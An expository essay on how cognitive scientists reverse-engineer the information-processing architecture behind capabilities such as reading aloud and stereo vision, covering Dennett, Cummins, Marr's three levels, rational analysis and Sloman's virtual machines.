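# How to Reverse-Engineer the Information-Processing Architecture Behind a Cognitive Capability

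## Cognitive capabilities and what it means to reverse-engineer them

A cognitive capability is something a person, an animal or a machine can reliably do with information over a range of inputs and conditions. Examples include seeing depth, recognising a face, adding two numbers and reading a word aloud. Reverse-engineering a capability means starting from the finished system and working out what inside it produces the capability. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all attempt this, mostly on the human brain, for which there is no blueprint.

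Reading aloud is an example of a cognitive capability. A literate adult who sees the word "yacht" says it in well under a second, even though the spelling barely suggests the sound. She can also pronounce "blick", a meaningless word she has never seen before. She does both without noticeable effort and can learn almost nothing about how she does it through introspection.

Reading aloud is a case of information-processing. The philosopher Aaron Sloman distinguishes machines that manipulate matter, machines that manipulate energy, and machines that acquire, store, transform, interpret and use information. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), he points out that one physical object can be all three at once. A reader burns sugar and pushes air through her throat, but she would also do that if she were humming. She is reading because the sounds she makes depend in the right way on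 the print.

The architecture of such a system consists of its parts, what each part does, and how they are connected and controlled. A subsystem is a part defined by its function. It need not occupy one place, and it may have subsystems of its own. In *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds*, García, Salcedo-Gómez and Vázquez-del-Mercado (2024) give the example of working memory, the capability to hold a little information in mind while using it. On one well-known model, it has a subsystem for speech sounds, another for visual and spatial material, a temporary store and a controlling "central executive". Any of these might have simpler cognitive parts, or the next level down might be neurons.

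A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses for that reason. When our reader looks at "yacht", some state of her brain presumably stands for a *y* in first position, and some later state for the sound she is about to make. The format of a representation is the form the information takes, such as a list, a map or a rate of firing. Coordination, which is easy to overlook, is the order, timing and control by which the subsystems work together. *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* uses the example of a car, whose motion we explain by its engine, transmission and wheels and how they interact. The same parts would not produce that motion if they were left unassembled.

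### Forward and reverse engineering

*Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994), is the best-known statement of the comparison with engineering. In forward engineering, as the paper describes it, a client says what the object must do, a designer divides the job among teams, and each team works on its own piece. Teams may also suggest changes, such as a saving or a way to merge two tasks, and even the client's original order can be revised.

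Reverse engineering means examining an object to infer the considerations that shaped it. Dennett imagines Raytheon wanting to compete with an electronic widget made by General Electric. Raytheon's engineers buy several of the widgets, run them, measure their performance, x-ray them and take them apart. For each component, they ask questions like "why did GE make these wires so heavy?", working on the assumption that there is always an answer.

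Dennett admits that this is too strong. Engineers put pointless things into their designs, forget to remove parts that no longer do anything, and overlook shortcuts that seem obvious afterwards. He still assumes good design by default, because someone who expects no reason for the heavy wires has nowhere to begin. For many artefacts, this assumption is a reasonable bet. If five teams independently design a wooden bridge for the same gorge and load, Dennett expects five very similar bridges, because the number of efficient ways to use wood is limited. The tighter the constraints on a task, the more one can infer about the mechanism from the task alone.

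Reverse engineering is less likely to work on brains. Dennett discusses a criticism that the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and others made of David Marr, the vision scientist whose three levels of analysis are described next. Marr's approach assumed that one could specify the function of vision and that the machinery performed it optimally, but natural selection does not follow a specification fixed in advance.

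Another difference between engineered and evolved systems matters more for finding subsystems. Two devices that work well separately may disrupt each other when connected. Engineers can't foresee every such interaction, so they insulate the parts and give each a single job. Evolution has no foresight. It generates huge numbers of poorly insulated designs, most of which fail, but occasionally an accidental interaction is useful and persists. Evolved systems therefore tend to contain parts with several functions at once.

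Dennett uses memory as an example. Models of thinking commonly separate a workspace, where the system handles current material, from a long-term store that supplies it. He saw nothing in the anatomy of the cortex that suggested such a division. The crude evidence of the time pointed to the same tissue doing both jobs, with lasting changes in its connections for long-term memory and fleeting ones for current thought. The two functions may share one space, or, he adds, it may have been a mistake to divide the job into workspace and store, and the real mechanism may be divided differently. A researcher who works only from the top down, from task to parts, could miss that last possibility, so Dennett wanted to supplement the method with work from the bottom up, building many small interacting elements and seeing what they do together.

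This led him to give up the presumption that each part has one purpose, but not the project of reverse-engineering organisms. He thought that biology is reverse engineering, and that many of its thousands of successes were possible because organs such as the heart and kidney are cleanly separated.

"Reverse engineering" also has a weaker sense. Miłkowski, in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, quotes a 1990 definition from software engineering on which reverse engineers identify a system's components and their relations, then describe the system in another form or more abstractly. This definition doesn't require the system to be well designed. Its drawback, which Miłkowski recognizes, is that it covers nearly every science of complex systems. He also answers the broader objection that evolved brains are too complex to take apart in this way. That objection assumes that the capacities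 of the whole must be a mere aggregate of the capacities of the parts, but defenders of decomposition treat such systems as an extreme case. For example, the pronunciation of "yacht" need not be stored in any one part of the reader.

### Capabilities and effects

Much of psychology consists of experiments that establish effects. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green than to name the colour of a green patch. *Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021) points out that the Stroop effect is this slowness, not an explanation of it, so the effect itself still needs to be explained.

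The philosopher Robert Cummins argues in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that the main things psychology has to explain are capacities (his word for capabilities), such as seeing depth or learning a language. Effects are secondary. Experimenters usually have to discover them, whereas everyone already knew that people can read. Predicting an effect is also different from understanding it. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did nothing to improve the tables.

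Cummins illustrates the distinction with two multiplying machines. The first uses the method of partial products taught at school. The second adds repeatedly, so it computes 12 × *N* by adding up twelve *N*s. Both can multiply, since both return the right product. But the second machine takes twice as long over 24 × *N* as over 12 × *N*, while the first takes about the same time over both, because its running time goes up in steps with the number of digits in the multiplier. Cummins calls the second machine's pattern the "linearity effect". The slowing is a by-product of how the machine multiplies, so it is evidence of the method, unlike the correct answers, which both machines produce.

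Effects are useful in the same way in the study of reading. In the Stroop effect, people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. This is of little interest as an achievement, but it suggests that skilled readers start processing a word whether or not they mean to. That would be hard to explain if reading began only with a decision to read.

It is not always obvious whether a behavior is a capability or an effect. Cummins adds a third machine, which multiplies by some other method, calculates how long a repeated adder would have taken, and waits that long before answering. The linearity effect is therefore part of what this machine computes. From outside, it would be hard to distinguish from a real repeated adder. An investigator might be able to disable the timer and leave the multiplier running, or might try numbers so large that calculating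 the delay could itself take too long for the response times to match. Psychologists have had the same dispute about mental imagery. People asked to imagine an object turning take longer for larger turns. Either they are rotating something like an inner picture, and the extra time is a by-product, or they are using what they know about real objects to estimate how long a real rotation would take.

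### Specifying a capability before looking inside

Finding out how a system does something is hard without a clear statement of what it does. Van Rooij and Baggio define a capacity as a more or less reliable ability to turn an initial state into a resulting state, and they want theorists to begin by writing down the set of inputs *I*, the set of outputs *O* and the mapping between them, *f*: *I* → *O*. For multiplication of whole numbers, the inputs are pairs of numbers, the outputs are numbers, and *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*. This description fits Cummins's first two machines equally well, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

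Reading aloud is harder to specify. The inputs include familiar words and made-up ones like "blick", which rules out any theory on which readers only look up whole words they have met before. The words may also be in capitals, handwriting or hard-to-read fonts. The outputs are spoken sounds, and since no dictionary gives the correct pronunciation of "blick", the specification has to include the pronunciations readers actually accept. The input also has to include the surrounding words, because "lead" rhymes with "bed" when it means the metal and with "bead" when it means a dog's leash, and no mapping from letters alone can get both right.

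Conditions also matter, including how long the word stays in view, how good the light is, and whether the reader is looking straight at it. So do the limits at which performance collapses, for instance with very long strings or upside-down print. Characteristic errors may be the most useful entry, because two systems that agree on every correct answer can still make different mistakes. When a learner pronounces "pint" to rhyme with "mint", her mistake makes sense if she is working from regularities of spelling, but much less sense if she is retrieving a stored pronunciation for the whole word.

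Van Rooij and Baggio think observations alone can reveal the mapping only for trivial capacities, where one can test the whole range of inputs. For other capacities, endless theories fit any finite set of observations, so the theorist has to propose a mapping and then refine it. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, add that a useful specification is usually precise or mathematical, that it has to take account of what the environment demands of the system, and that researchers often revise it while they are investigating the mechanism. In their example from genetics, biologists set out to explain how genes produce visible traits, but during that work George Beadle and Edward Tatum recast genes as producers of enzymes, which changed what had to be explained.

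For some capabilities, an independent specification may not be available. Cummins gives the example of chess. A player can be described as a function from board positions to moves, but good players choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days. A great many functions would count as intelligent chess, and in practice the only way to specify one is to write a program that plays. The description of what needs explaining then already contains one explanation of it, and it is unclear how to compare that explanation with a rival. Reading single words aloud is much closer to multiplication than to chess in this respect, which is one reason studying it has been so productive.

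### Functional analysis and the little man in the head

Once a capability is specified, the usual next step is functional analysis. Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), describes this as breaking a capability down into other capabilities that, when exercised in an organised way, amount to exercising the first. His standard example is an assembly line. Each worker can do only one simple task, but the line can make the product because the tasks happen in the right order.

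The simpler capabilities need not belong to separate parts. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, but the whole person does each step, such as stirring. Similarly, a person multiplying 27 by 32 on paper works out 54 and 810 one digit at a time, then adds them column by column to get 864. One of those steps is adding 5 and 1, but as far as anyone knows, she has no component whose job is to do that. This is easy to forget when looking at a diagram full of boxes. Each box stands for a capability, which may or may not correspond to a distinct part of the brain.

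Breaking a capability down into simpler ones does not always explain it. Cummins gives a deliberately silly example, in which each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise and the noises combine into the overall noise of the circulation. This is true but explains little, because the parts do the same sort of thing as the whole and there is hardly any organisation to describe. An analysis explains more when the simpler capabilities are much less sophisticated than the one under study, when they differ from it in kind, and when much of the capability comes from how they are organised. For reading aloud, a first analysis might have subsystems that identify letters, retrieve the sounds of known words, assemble sounds for unknown strings, and prepare the movements of speech. How good this analysis is depends on how well the subsystems can themselves be broken down, since identifying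 letters is still a complex task.

Functional analysis faces an old objection. Suppose someone explains reading by saying that the eyes send an image to a part of the brain that recognises the word. That part now does what we wanted to explain, as if a little man, a homunculus, sat inside the head reading the image. If we explain his reading in the same way, he needs a smaller man inside him, and so on for ever. Functional analysis seems to make this mistake many times over, because it posits recognisers, retrievers and central executives.

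The reply is that the regress is endless only if each little man, or homunculus, has the same ability as the one before. Dennett made this point in 1978, and in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) he quotes the passage and says he still thinks it "basically right". The first division of the task produces homunculi. Further divisions break each of them into smaller and, above all, less clever ones, until what remains is something like picking the larger of two numbers when directed to, which a machine can do. The reply works only if the analysis reaches tasks that simple. A theory that stops at a box called "recognise the word" hasn't answered the objection, even if it specifies many inputs to the box. Nor has a theory that leaves a central executive unanalysed.

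John Searle thought that even breaking a system down to its lowest level would not get rid of the little man. As Graham Clark (2001) relates in a commentary on Dennett's 1994 paper, Searle argued that the zeros and ones at that level are an observer's interpretation, not part of the system's physics, so the little man is still there, as the observer outside the system. This is a serious worry about what makes a physical process a computation, but it is separate from the regress. If a mechanism turns print into the right sounds by steps that each need no understanding, there is no reader inside it, whatever we call the steps.

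Dennett later revised this picture but kept its logic. His committee of homunculi had suggested a bureaucracy with clear reporting lines. He came to think that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence in their networks, and said he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". If he is right, the lowest level may be organised very differently from a flow chart.

Cummins points out that a successful analysis shows only one way to produce the capability, and the brain may use another. Subdividing the analysis further doesn't solve this problem. Finding out which way the brain uses takes other evidence, from lesions (damage to particular parts), working models, and timing effects like the one that revealed the repeated adder. For reading aloud, that evidence has to establish which subsystems take part when someone says "yacht" or "blick", what information each one uses,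 what format they represent it in, and how the brain coordinates them so that the right word comes out in time.

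## Marr's three levels of analysis

To explain how someone reads "yacht" aloud, we need to know what mapping from print to sound she has learned, what steps take her from one to the other, and which cells carry out those steps. David Marr thought that researchers often confused these questions, for example by studying nerve cells to answer a question about the task. In *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he separated them into three levels of analysis.

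Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. At the top level, which he calls computational theory, one asks what the device computes and why. The register computes addition, the mapping that takes (3, 4) to 7, and this mapping is the same in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. It computes addition rather than multiplication because the mathematical properties of addition match the rules a shopping bill should follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier shouldn't change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying something and then returning it should leave the customer with as much money as she started with.

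Marr overstates slightly when he calls it a theorem that the rules define addition. Suppose a register cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root of the sum. It would obey all four rules, yet it would charge about $4.50 for a $3 loaf and a $4 cheese. A further rule, that *n* loaves cost *n* times as much as one, would exclude this register. Marr's example still works, but the slip shows how hard it is to be sure that a set of constraints allows only one function.

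The middle level, representation and algorithm, concerns how the device does the computation. It covers the representation of the input and output, such as Arabic numerals, and the procedure for getting from one to the other, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The procedure depends on the representation, and vice versa, since carrying digits doesn't work with Roman numerals. The bottom level, hardware implementation, concerns what physically carries out the procedure. An electronic cash register and a child with a pencil may follow the same steps on different hardware. Cummins's two multiplying machines share the top level but differ at the middle one.

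Many accounts of Marr's top level include what a system computes but omit why it computes that. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that the "why" connects the function to the world outside the system. Their example is the neural integrator, a brainstem network that helps to control eye movements. Its inputs code the eyes' velocity and its outputs code their position, so it computes an integral, adding up velocity over time. Because a moving eye changes position by exactly the integral of its velocity, a network that integrates sends the eyes to the right place, while one that factorised numbers would not. This explanation rests on a fact about eyes and would hold whatever the network was made of.

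Marr (1976) listed four levels rather than three in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with a level for mechanisms such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the basic components. The scheme grew out of long discussions with his collaborator Tomaso Poggio, who had studied the fly's visual system at the levels of circuits, algorithms and behaviour. Poggio (2012) recalls in *The Levels of Understanding Framework, Revised* that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation.

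### Stereo vision: the computational theory

Stereo vision is the capability to see depth by comparing the images in the two eyes. A finger near your face seems to jump against the far wall when you close one eye and then the other, because the eyes see it from different places. The difference between an object's positions in the two images is called its disparity, which the brain can use to estimate distance.

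Once the brain has the disparity, it can calculate depth with trigonometry. Finding which point in one image matches which point in the other is harder. Suppose each eye sees a row of four identical dots. Any dot in the left eye's image could match any dot in the right eye's, which makes 16 possible matches. Only four are correct, and Marr calls the other 12 false targets. People who look at such a display see four dots side by side at about the same depth, never a line of dots receding into the distance, although a different set of matches would produce one.

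The psychologist Bela Julesz had shown that people can match the two images without first recognising objects in each. In his random-dot stereograms, each image on its own is meaningless speckle, but one patch of dots sits slightly further to the side in one image than in the other. When each eye sees one of the images, the patch appears to float in front of the background or behind it.

Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, looked for help in the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. Matter also comes in cohesive objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. These two facts become constraints on matching:

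- **Uniqueness:** each item in one image has at most one disparity, so it matches at most one item in the other image.
- **Continuity:** disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, since the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

The constraints hold only if each item corresponds to a definite place on a surface. The brightness at a point in the image may not, because light from two surfaces can reach the same point, as it does from a goldfish and the glass of its bowl. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from only one surface. Marr later added a compatibility constraint, under which two items can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In a stereogram, for example, black dots match only black dots.

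Marr uses random-dot images to argue that the constraints are enough to pick out the correct matches. Let *v* be the fraction of positions that hold a black dot. At the correct disparity the two images line up, so a fraction *v* of positions produce a match. At a wrong disparity, dots match only by coincidence, at a fraction *v*² of positions. If a tenth of the positions hold dots, a patch of 500 positions at a single depth yields about 50 matches at the correct disparity and about 5 at any other. Continuity favours disparities where matches cluster, and uniqueness allows only one disparity for each dot. As long as the surface has enough detail and its depth doesn't change too fast, only the physically correct solution satisfies both constraints. This completes the computational theory, which doesn't refer to any cell or procedure.

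### The algorithm and what neurons would need to run it

Marr and Poggio's first algorithm is a network with one cell for every combination of a position and a disparity. A cell that is on represents a match between two particular dots. At the start, the cells for all possible matches are on, including those for false targets. Nearby cells at the same disparity then excite each other, which implements continuity. Cells that represent rival matches for the same dot inhibit each other, which implements uniqueness.

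All the cells update together, over and over, by the rule

*C*ₜ₊₁ = σ(*E*ₜ − ε*R*ₜ + *C*₀)

Here *C*ₜ₊₁ is the cell's next state, *E*ₜ and *R*ₜ are the numbers of its supporters and rivals that are on, and *C*₀ is 1 if the cell was a possible match at the start and 0 if it wasn't. The constant ε sets the strength of inhibition. The cell's next state is on if the total exceeds the threshold σ and off otherwise. In their simulations, Marr and Poggio set ε to 2 and σ to 3, and took supporters from a disc five cells across.

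The counts in these examples are invented. A correct match with 11 supporters and 4 rivals scores 11 − 8 + 1 = 4, which is above 3, so it stays on. A false target with 5 supporters and 4 rivals scores 5 − 8 + 1 = −2 and goes off. A correct match with 8 supporters and 5 rivals also goes off, because it scores 8 − 10 + 1 = −1. Once its rivals have gone off, 4 supporters are enough to bring it back on, with a score of 4 − 0 + 1 = 5. Even a position with no dot, where *C*₀ is 0, comes on with 4 supporters and no rivals, so the network fills in the surface between the dots, as people do when they look at a sparse stereogram.

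On a stereogram with dots in half the positions, the network settled on the correct stack of surfaces by the fourteenth round. It could handle dot densities from 50 per cent to below 10 per cent, and 5 per cent with a threshold that adjusted to the amount of activity.

A brain that used this algorithm would need many cells, each sharply tuned to a particular disparity and responding in much the same way to any kind of item it was matching. Cells tuned to the same disparity would be grouped in layers, stripes or columns. Cells in the same layer would excite each other, and cells in different layers would inhibit each other along the two lines of sight. Marr and Poggio listed these requirements as questions for physiologists. They also noted an alternative in which the brain has only three broad pools of cells, one for points nearer than where the eyes converge, one for points beyond it and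 one for points at about the same depth.

### A second algorithm for the same problem

The evidence Marr reviews went against the network. The network can solve a stereogram without any equivalent of eye movements, but people who keep their eyes still can fuse the two images only over a small range of disparities, about 6 to 18 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Some people can still see depth when one image is 15 per cent larger than the other. People can also easily fuse a sharp image with a badly blurred one, which is hard to explain if the brain matches individual dots. Physiologists' recordings looked more like the three pools than like many finely tuned layers.

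The finding that had made networks of this kind attractive was also weaker evidence for them than it had seemed. Derek Fender and Julesz had shown that once people fuse two images, an experimenter can pull the images about two degrees apart before the fusion breaks. People can then fuse them again only after the experimenter brings them back to within a fraction of a degree. Such persistence is typical of networks whose cells support each other. But it covered a far wider range than matching did, so Marr concluded that it probably came from a memory that stores the results of matching.

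Marr and Poggio proposed a different algorithm in 1979, which mostly avoids the false targets that their first one had to sort through. It begins by blurring both images heavily and marking the edges, where brightness changes sharply. A heavily blurred image has few edges, and they lie far apart, so the system can search a fairly wide range of disparities and still find only one candidate match. The resulting rough depths guide the search in a less blurred version, and so on to the finest detail. According to the theory, the coarse matches in people also steer the eyes to bring fine details into range, while a memory stores the depths found so far. Eric Grimson's computer version used three degrees of blur on a difficult random-dot stereogram and got fewer than 0.1 per cent of points wrong, all at the borders of the floating square.

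Both algorithms serve the same computational theory. They bear out Cummins's point that an analysis can succeed without being the one the brain uses. The first algorithm solved stereograms well, and Marr still rejected it, because people failed and succeeded under different conditions from the network. (Cognitive scientists call two systems strongly equivalent only if their procedures match as well as their outputs.)

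This change did not affect the computational theory, which Marr took as a sign that the levels are distinct. However, a theory compatible with both algorithms gains little support from the success of either. It explains why matching dots by uniqueness and continuity yields true depths, but leaves open almost everything about how people do the matching. At the bottom level, Marr had only sketches of how single cells might detect disparity. He thought a full neural account of the second algorithm wasn't worth the considerable work until tests had shown that the algorithm was roughly right.

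### Other kinds of level

Marr compared his top level to what the linguist Noam Chomsky called competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, as opposed to performance, her actual use of it, including slips and memory lapses. The comparison is loose. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on the philosophy blog *Brains*, points out that a theory of competence includes rules for producing and recognising sentences, whereas Marr's top level only has to specify the mapping from inputs to outputs. Basileios Kroustallis replied in a comment that Marr also wanted physical constraints, such as the smoothness of surfaces, and a proof that they suffice. Chomsky's competence has no obvious counterpart to these.

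In 1982, the computer scientist Allen Newell distinguished a knowledge level from a symbol level. A knowledge-level description specifies a system's goals and what it knows, and predicts that it will take whatever action it knows will serve those goals. A symbol-level description specifies the data structures and programs that make this behaviour possible. Newell's levels are layers of a machine, each implemented in the one below, whereas Marr's are three kinds of question about one system.

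Dennett's three stances are strategies for prediction. One can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics, from its design by assuming it works properly, or by treating it as a rational player that wants to win. With the third strategy, one can often predict that the computer will save its queen without explaining how it chooses moves or why the function it computes suits the task.

Marr may not use "level" consistently. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's three levels*, argues that he conflates changes of grain with changes of contextual function. In the cash register, going from the whole sum to the carrying of one digit, and then to a logic gate, is a change of grain because the parts get smaller. Going from "this circuit adds" to "this circuit totals the bill" is a change of contextual function, because the parts stay the same size but the description now includes what the circuit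 is for. If these are different kinds of step, the steps from task to neuron don't form a single series of levels. A logic gate computes something, by some procedure, in some material, so all three of Marr's questions apply to it as well as to the whole register.

Bechtel and Shagrir accept the distinction and use it to defend Marr. They read his levels as levels of analysis, which are unrelated to the size of the parts. This rescues the framework, but it means that "the implementation level" is not a particular layer of the brain. An investigator has to specify the system before the three questions have definite answers.

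### The argument for starting at the top

Marr thought that computational theory was the most neglected level and the most important, and that researchers should usually begin there. The argument depends on four claims:

1. What a perceptual system computes depends more on the problem it has to solve than on the hardware it runs on.
2. It is easier to understand an algorithm from the problem it solves than from the mechanism that runs it.
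3. The three levels are only loosely coupled, so one can study the problem before knowing the algorithm or the hardware.
4. By studying the task and the environment, one can find out which function the system computes.

Marr supported the claim about understanding algorithms with a comparison to birds. Someone who studies only feathers will never understand flight, because the shape of a wing makes sense only in light of aerodynamics. Stereo vision gave him a better example. Parvati Dev had built a network much like Marr and Poggio's, but in hers the rival matches that inhibited each other lay along a single line straight out from the viewer. This implies that a viewer can see only one surface in any direction, which is false, since someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom. The correct constraint is that each visible marking lies on only one surface.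 Dev's mistake would have been hard to find by studying her network alone. According to Marr, none of the earlier programs came with an analysis of the matching problem, and each left out or misstated at least one constraint.

But stereo vision was an unusually good case for Marr because an experiment had already isolated the task, which counts against the idea that theory comes before data. In his paper on the four levels, Marr wrote that the problem was well defined "essentially because of" Julesz's demonstration that people need no cues from either image alone. The neural integrator has a similar history. Theorists inferred that the network was integrating only after physiologists found that its input was velocity and its output was position.

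Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, argues more broadly against starting at the top level. The paper was one side of a published debate in which Máté Lengyel, another computational neuroscientist, defended the framework. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Pillow used to teach the levels, doesn't want the field to forget them, and recommends Lengyel's piece to anyone who has never heard of them. He objects that Marr's followers treat one level as superior and one order of work as correct.

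Pillow thinks the recommended order has succeeded mainly on easy problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress worked out how an animal could locate a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. The signals would travel along paths of different lengths to cells that respond when signals from both ears arrive together. Decades later, researchers found such paths in the owl's brainstem. The order failed for object recognition, which is a much harder problem. Marr's proposals for it were dead ends in computer vision, and programs that learn from large sets of images overtook them. Neuroscientists also discovered many things they had not expected from analysing the task, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

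Part of this criticism can be answered. A learning program recognises objects better than Marr's program, but that doesn't show which of the two is more like a brain. The discovery of grid cells left open what they compute and why, which is a question for the top level. But the history does damage the claim that one can find the function by studying the task. The psychologist Shimon Edelman argues that Marr was wrong about the purpose of vision, because natural scenes don't divide into a definite list of objects for vision to recover. If so, the failure began at the top level, where the work was supposed to be safest. Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr was too optimistic in thinking that the relevant facts about the environment are always apparent, and that a mistaken idea of the task will spoil every explanation built on it.

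Pillow also doubts that the levels are as separable in brains as they are in digital computers. A programmer can choose a method for sorting a list without thinking about the chips that will run it. In a neural network, the pattern of connections may be both the hardware and the algorithm, and what the network can compute often depends on its architecture and on how it learned. Marr and Poggio described their levels as "nearly independent" in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), and Pillow thinks brains lack this independence.

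Bechtel and Shagrir offer a stronger defence, arguing that the middle level captures patterns of organisation that work the same way in different materials. When two components suppress each other, for example, the pair can act as a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal falls well below that strength. Biologists first noticed how common this pattern was in gene networks, but the analysis does not depend on what the components are. If explanations could describe only particular neurons, no one could say what two such switches have in common. This argument doesn't require the levels to be independent. Hardware can rule out an algorithm, and knowing the algorithm can help a physiologist decide what to look for, but the three levels still address different questions.

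Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, prefers to start at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three. A model at this level specifies representations and steps, so researchers can test it against choices and response times, brain activity, and a theory of the ideal solution. Work at the computational or implementational level lacks this advantage. Love points out that even a scanner that recorded every neuron at every moment wouldn't by itself show how to teach a child or treat depression.

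Love's best example concerns how people learn categories. They might store the individual examples they have met and compare new items with those, or they might store an average, or prototype. Psychologists had argued for decades over a standard experiment because models of both kinds fit people's choices very well. A theory of the task can't settle the question, because both models do the same job. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love measured how well brain activity during the task predicted changes in each model's internal state, and the predictions were better for the model that stored examples. This method can only compare models that someone has already thought of, and it assumes that the better model is the one whose states are easier to predict from the brain.

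### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson turned the top-down approach into a method, which he called rational analysis, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). It has six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the system's computational limits.
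4. Work out the best behaviour, given those goals, that environment and those limits.
5. Compare this prediction with what people actually do.
6. If the two disagree, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Anderson applied it to memory, taking the goal to be retrieving facts that are useful now. Let *p* be the probability that a particular memory is needed, *G* the gain from retrieving it if it is, and *C* the cost of searching for it. An ideal memory system continues the search as long as *pG* is greater than *C*. To model the environment, Anderson and Lael Schooler counted how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines. The longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, with the probability falling quickly at first and then more slowly. Human forgetting follows a similar curve. Forgetting may therefore be a sensible response to a world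 in which old information becomes less likely to matter over time, rather than a defect of memory.

Love objects that the method puts too few limits on the theorist. When a rational account fails, she can change her assumptions about the goal or the environment until some optimal solution matches the behaviour. In the memory formula, for example, people who stop searching when *p* falls below 0.1 are behaving optimally if *G* is ten times *C*, and people who stop at 0.5 are behaving optimally if *G* is twice *C*. Unless someone measures *G* and *C* independently, every stopping point is optimal for some pair of values, and a theorist following the sixth step would look for that pair.

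This problem is less serious when the assumptions come from something other than the behaviour being explained. Anderson and Schooler took their curve from newspapers, so it could have failed to match the results of memory experiments. Marr and Poggio took their constraints from facts about surfaces that anyone can check. An account whose goals and costs come only from the behaviour it explains has no such independent check.

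Many later researchers have used Bayesian probability theory, which gives the best way to revise beliefs in light of evidence, to work out the optimal solution. Bechtel and Shagrir note that Marr wanted the function the system actually computes, whereas the Bayesians describe the one it ought to compute and assume the system comes close. Some Bayesians add limits on memory or computation to explain why people fall short. *Thirty years after Marr's Vision* (Peebles and Cooper, 2014) describes how Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman follow this strategy, starting from the ideal solution and looking for algorithms that approximate it with limited resources. Love replies that people fall short for other reasons too, and that in some tasks those with less capacity do better. A child, an older adult and a patient with brain damage are unlikely to differ only in how closely they approximate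 a single ideal.

Anderson wrote of the middle level that "all mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same" (quoted by Love). By that standard, Marr and Poggio's two stereo algorithms are the same proposal, although only the second explains why people can fuse a sharp image with a blurred one.

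## How many levels of implementation matter

Marr treated the physical side of a system as a single level, hardware implementation. When someone reads "yacht" aloud, that level includes brain regions, nerve cells, the channels in each cell's membrane and the molecules that make up the channels. An explanation of how the person reads the word can't describe all of this, so we need a way to decide how far down it should go.

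The levels that matter here are either levels of composition, as molecules make up cells and cells make up a brain, or layers in which one machine runs on another, as a chess program runs on a computer. Marr's levels don't settle how many of these matter, because his levels are kinds of question rather than layers of a brain.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a working system defined by its information processing rather than its physical make-up. Word processors, email systems and chess programs are virtual machines. Each needs a physical machine to run on, but Sloman argues that its parts need not match the parts of that physical machine one for one.

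In a program, list A can have list B as one of its items while B has A as one of its own. Sloman calls this a containment loop. Chips can't physically contain each other this way, just as a piston inside a bulldozer's engine can't also contain the engine. The computer gets the effect by storing the address of each list inside the other. It may also move a program's data around its memory, so the location of a chess position can change from one second to the next. The same physical pattern can also do different jobs. The bits 01000001 stand for the number 65 in one program and the letter A in another.

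Sloman suspects that brains may be like software in this respect, in which case searching for the neurons that correspond to each conscious state could be hopeless. But software shows only that such a mismatch between parts and jobs is possible. Many fly neurons have the same known job in every fly, so parts match jobs fairly neatly in at least some nervous systems.

He also thinks that part of a mental state's implementation can lie outside the head. Someone's belief that a shop is open can become false when the owner locks the door, without any change in the believer's brain.

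An old objection to treating virtual machines as real causes is that every voltage in a computer follows from earlier voltages and the laws of physics. A chess program's decision to move its queen therefore seems to be what philosophers call epiphenomenal, with no effects of its own.

Sloman replies that this objection treats causation like a fluid in limited supply, with none left for anything else if physics has it all. He prefers to understand causes through conditionals, statements about what would happen if something else did. If the program had rated a bishop move higher, the bishop would have moved on the screen. That conditional is true, and so is a very long one about voltages. An event can have more than one set of sufficient conditions, so the conditional about the bishop can be true even if physics is causally complete. Causes can also run upwards from the hardware to the program,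 as when a power cut ends the game.

Someone who thinks a cause must contribute something that nothing else does can reject this account of causation and keep the objection. But for reverse engineering, the conditionals are what we need, because in an experiment we change one thing and see what else changes. The conditionals also partly answer Searle's worry that a computation exists only in an observer's interpretation, since they hold whether or not anyone is observing.

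### A chess program and the layers below it

Suppose someone writes a chess program in Python. An interpreter, which is itself a program, reads and executes the Python instructions. The interpreter runs on an operating system, which allocates memory and processing time, and the operating system runs on a processor. The owner has three complaints, with numbers invented for this example.

The chess program lost a knight because it looks only three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), and its opponent took the knight on the fourth. This explanation is at the level of the program, since it would lose the knight in the same way on a different processor.

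The program was also slow. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking three half-moves ahead means examining about 28,000 positions, which took 14 seconds. It took this long because the interpreter translates each instruction again every time that instruction runs. A version compiled in advance into the processor's own instructions would choose the same moves 50 times faster.

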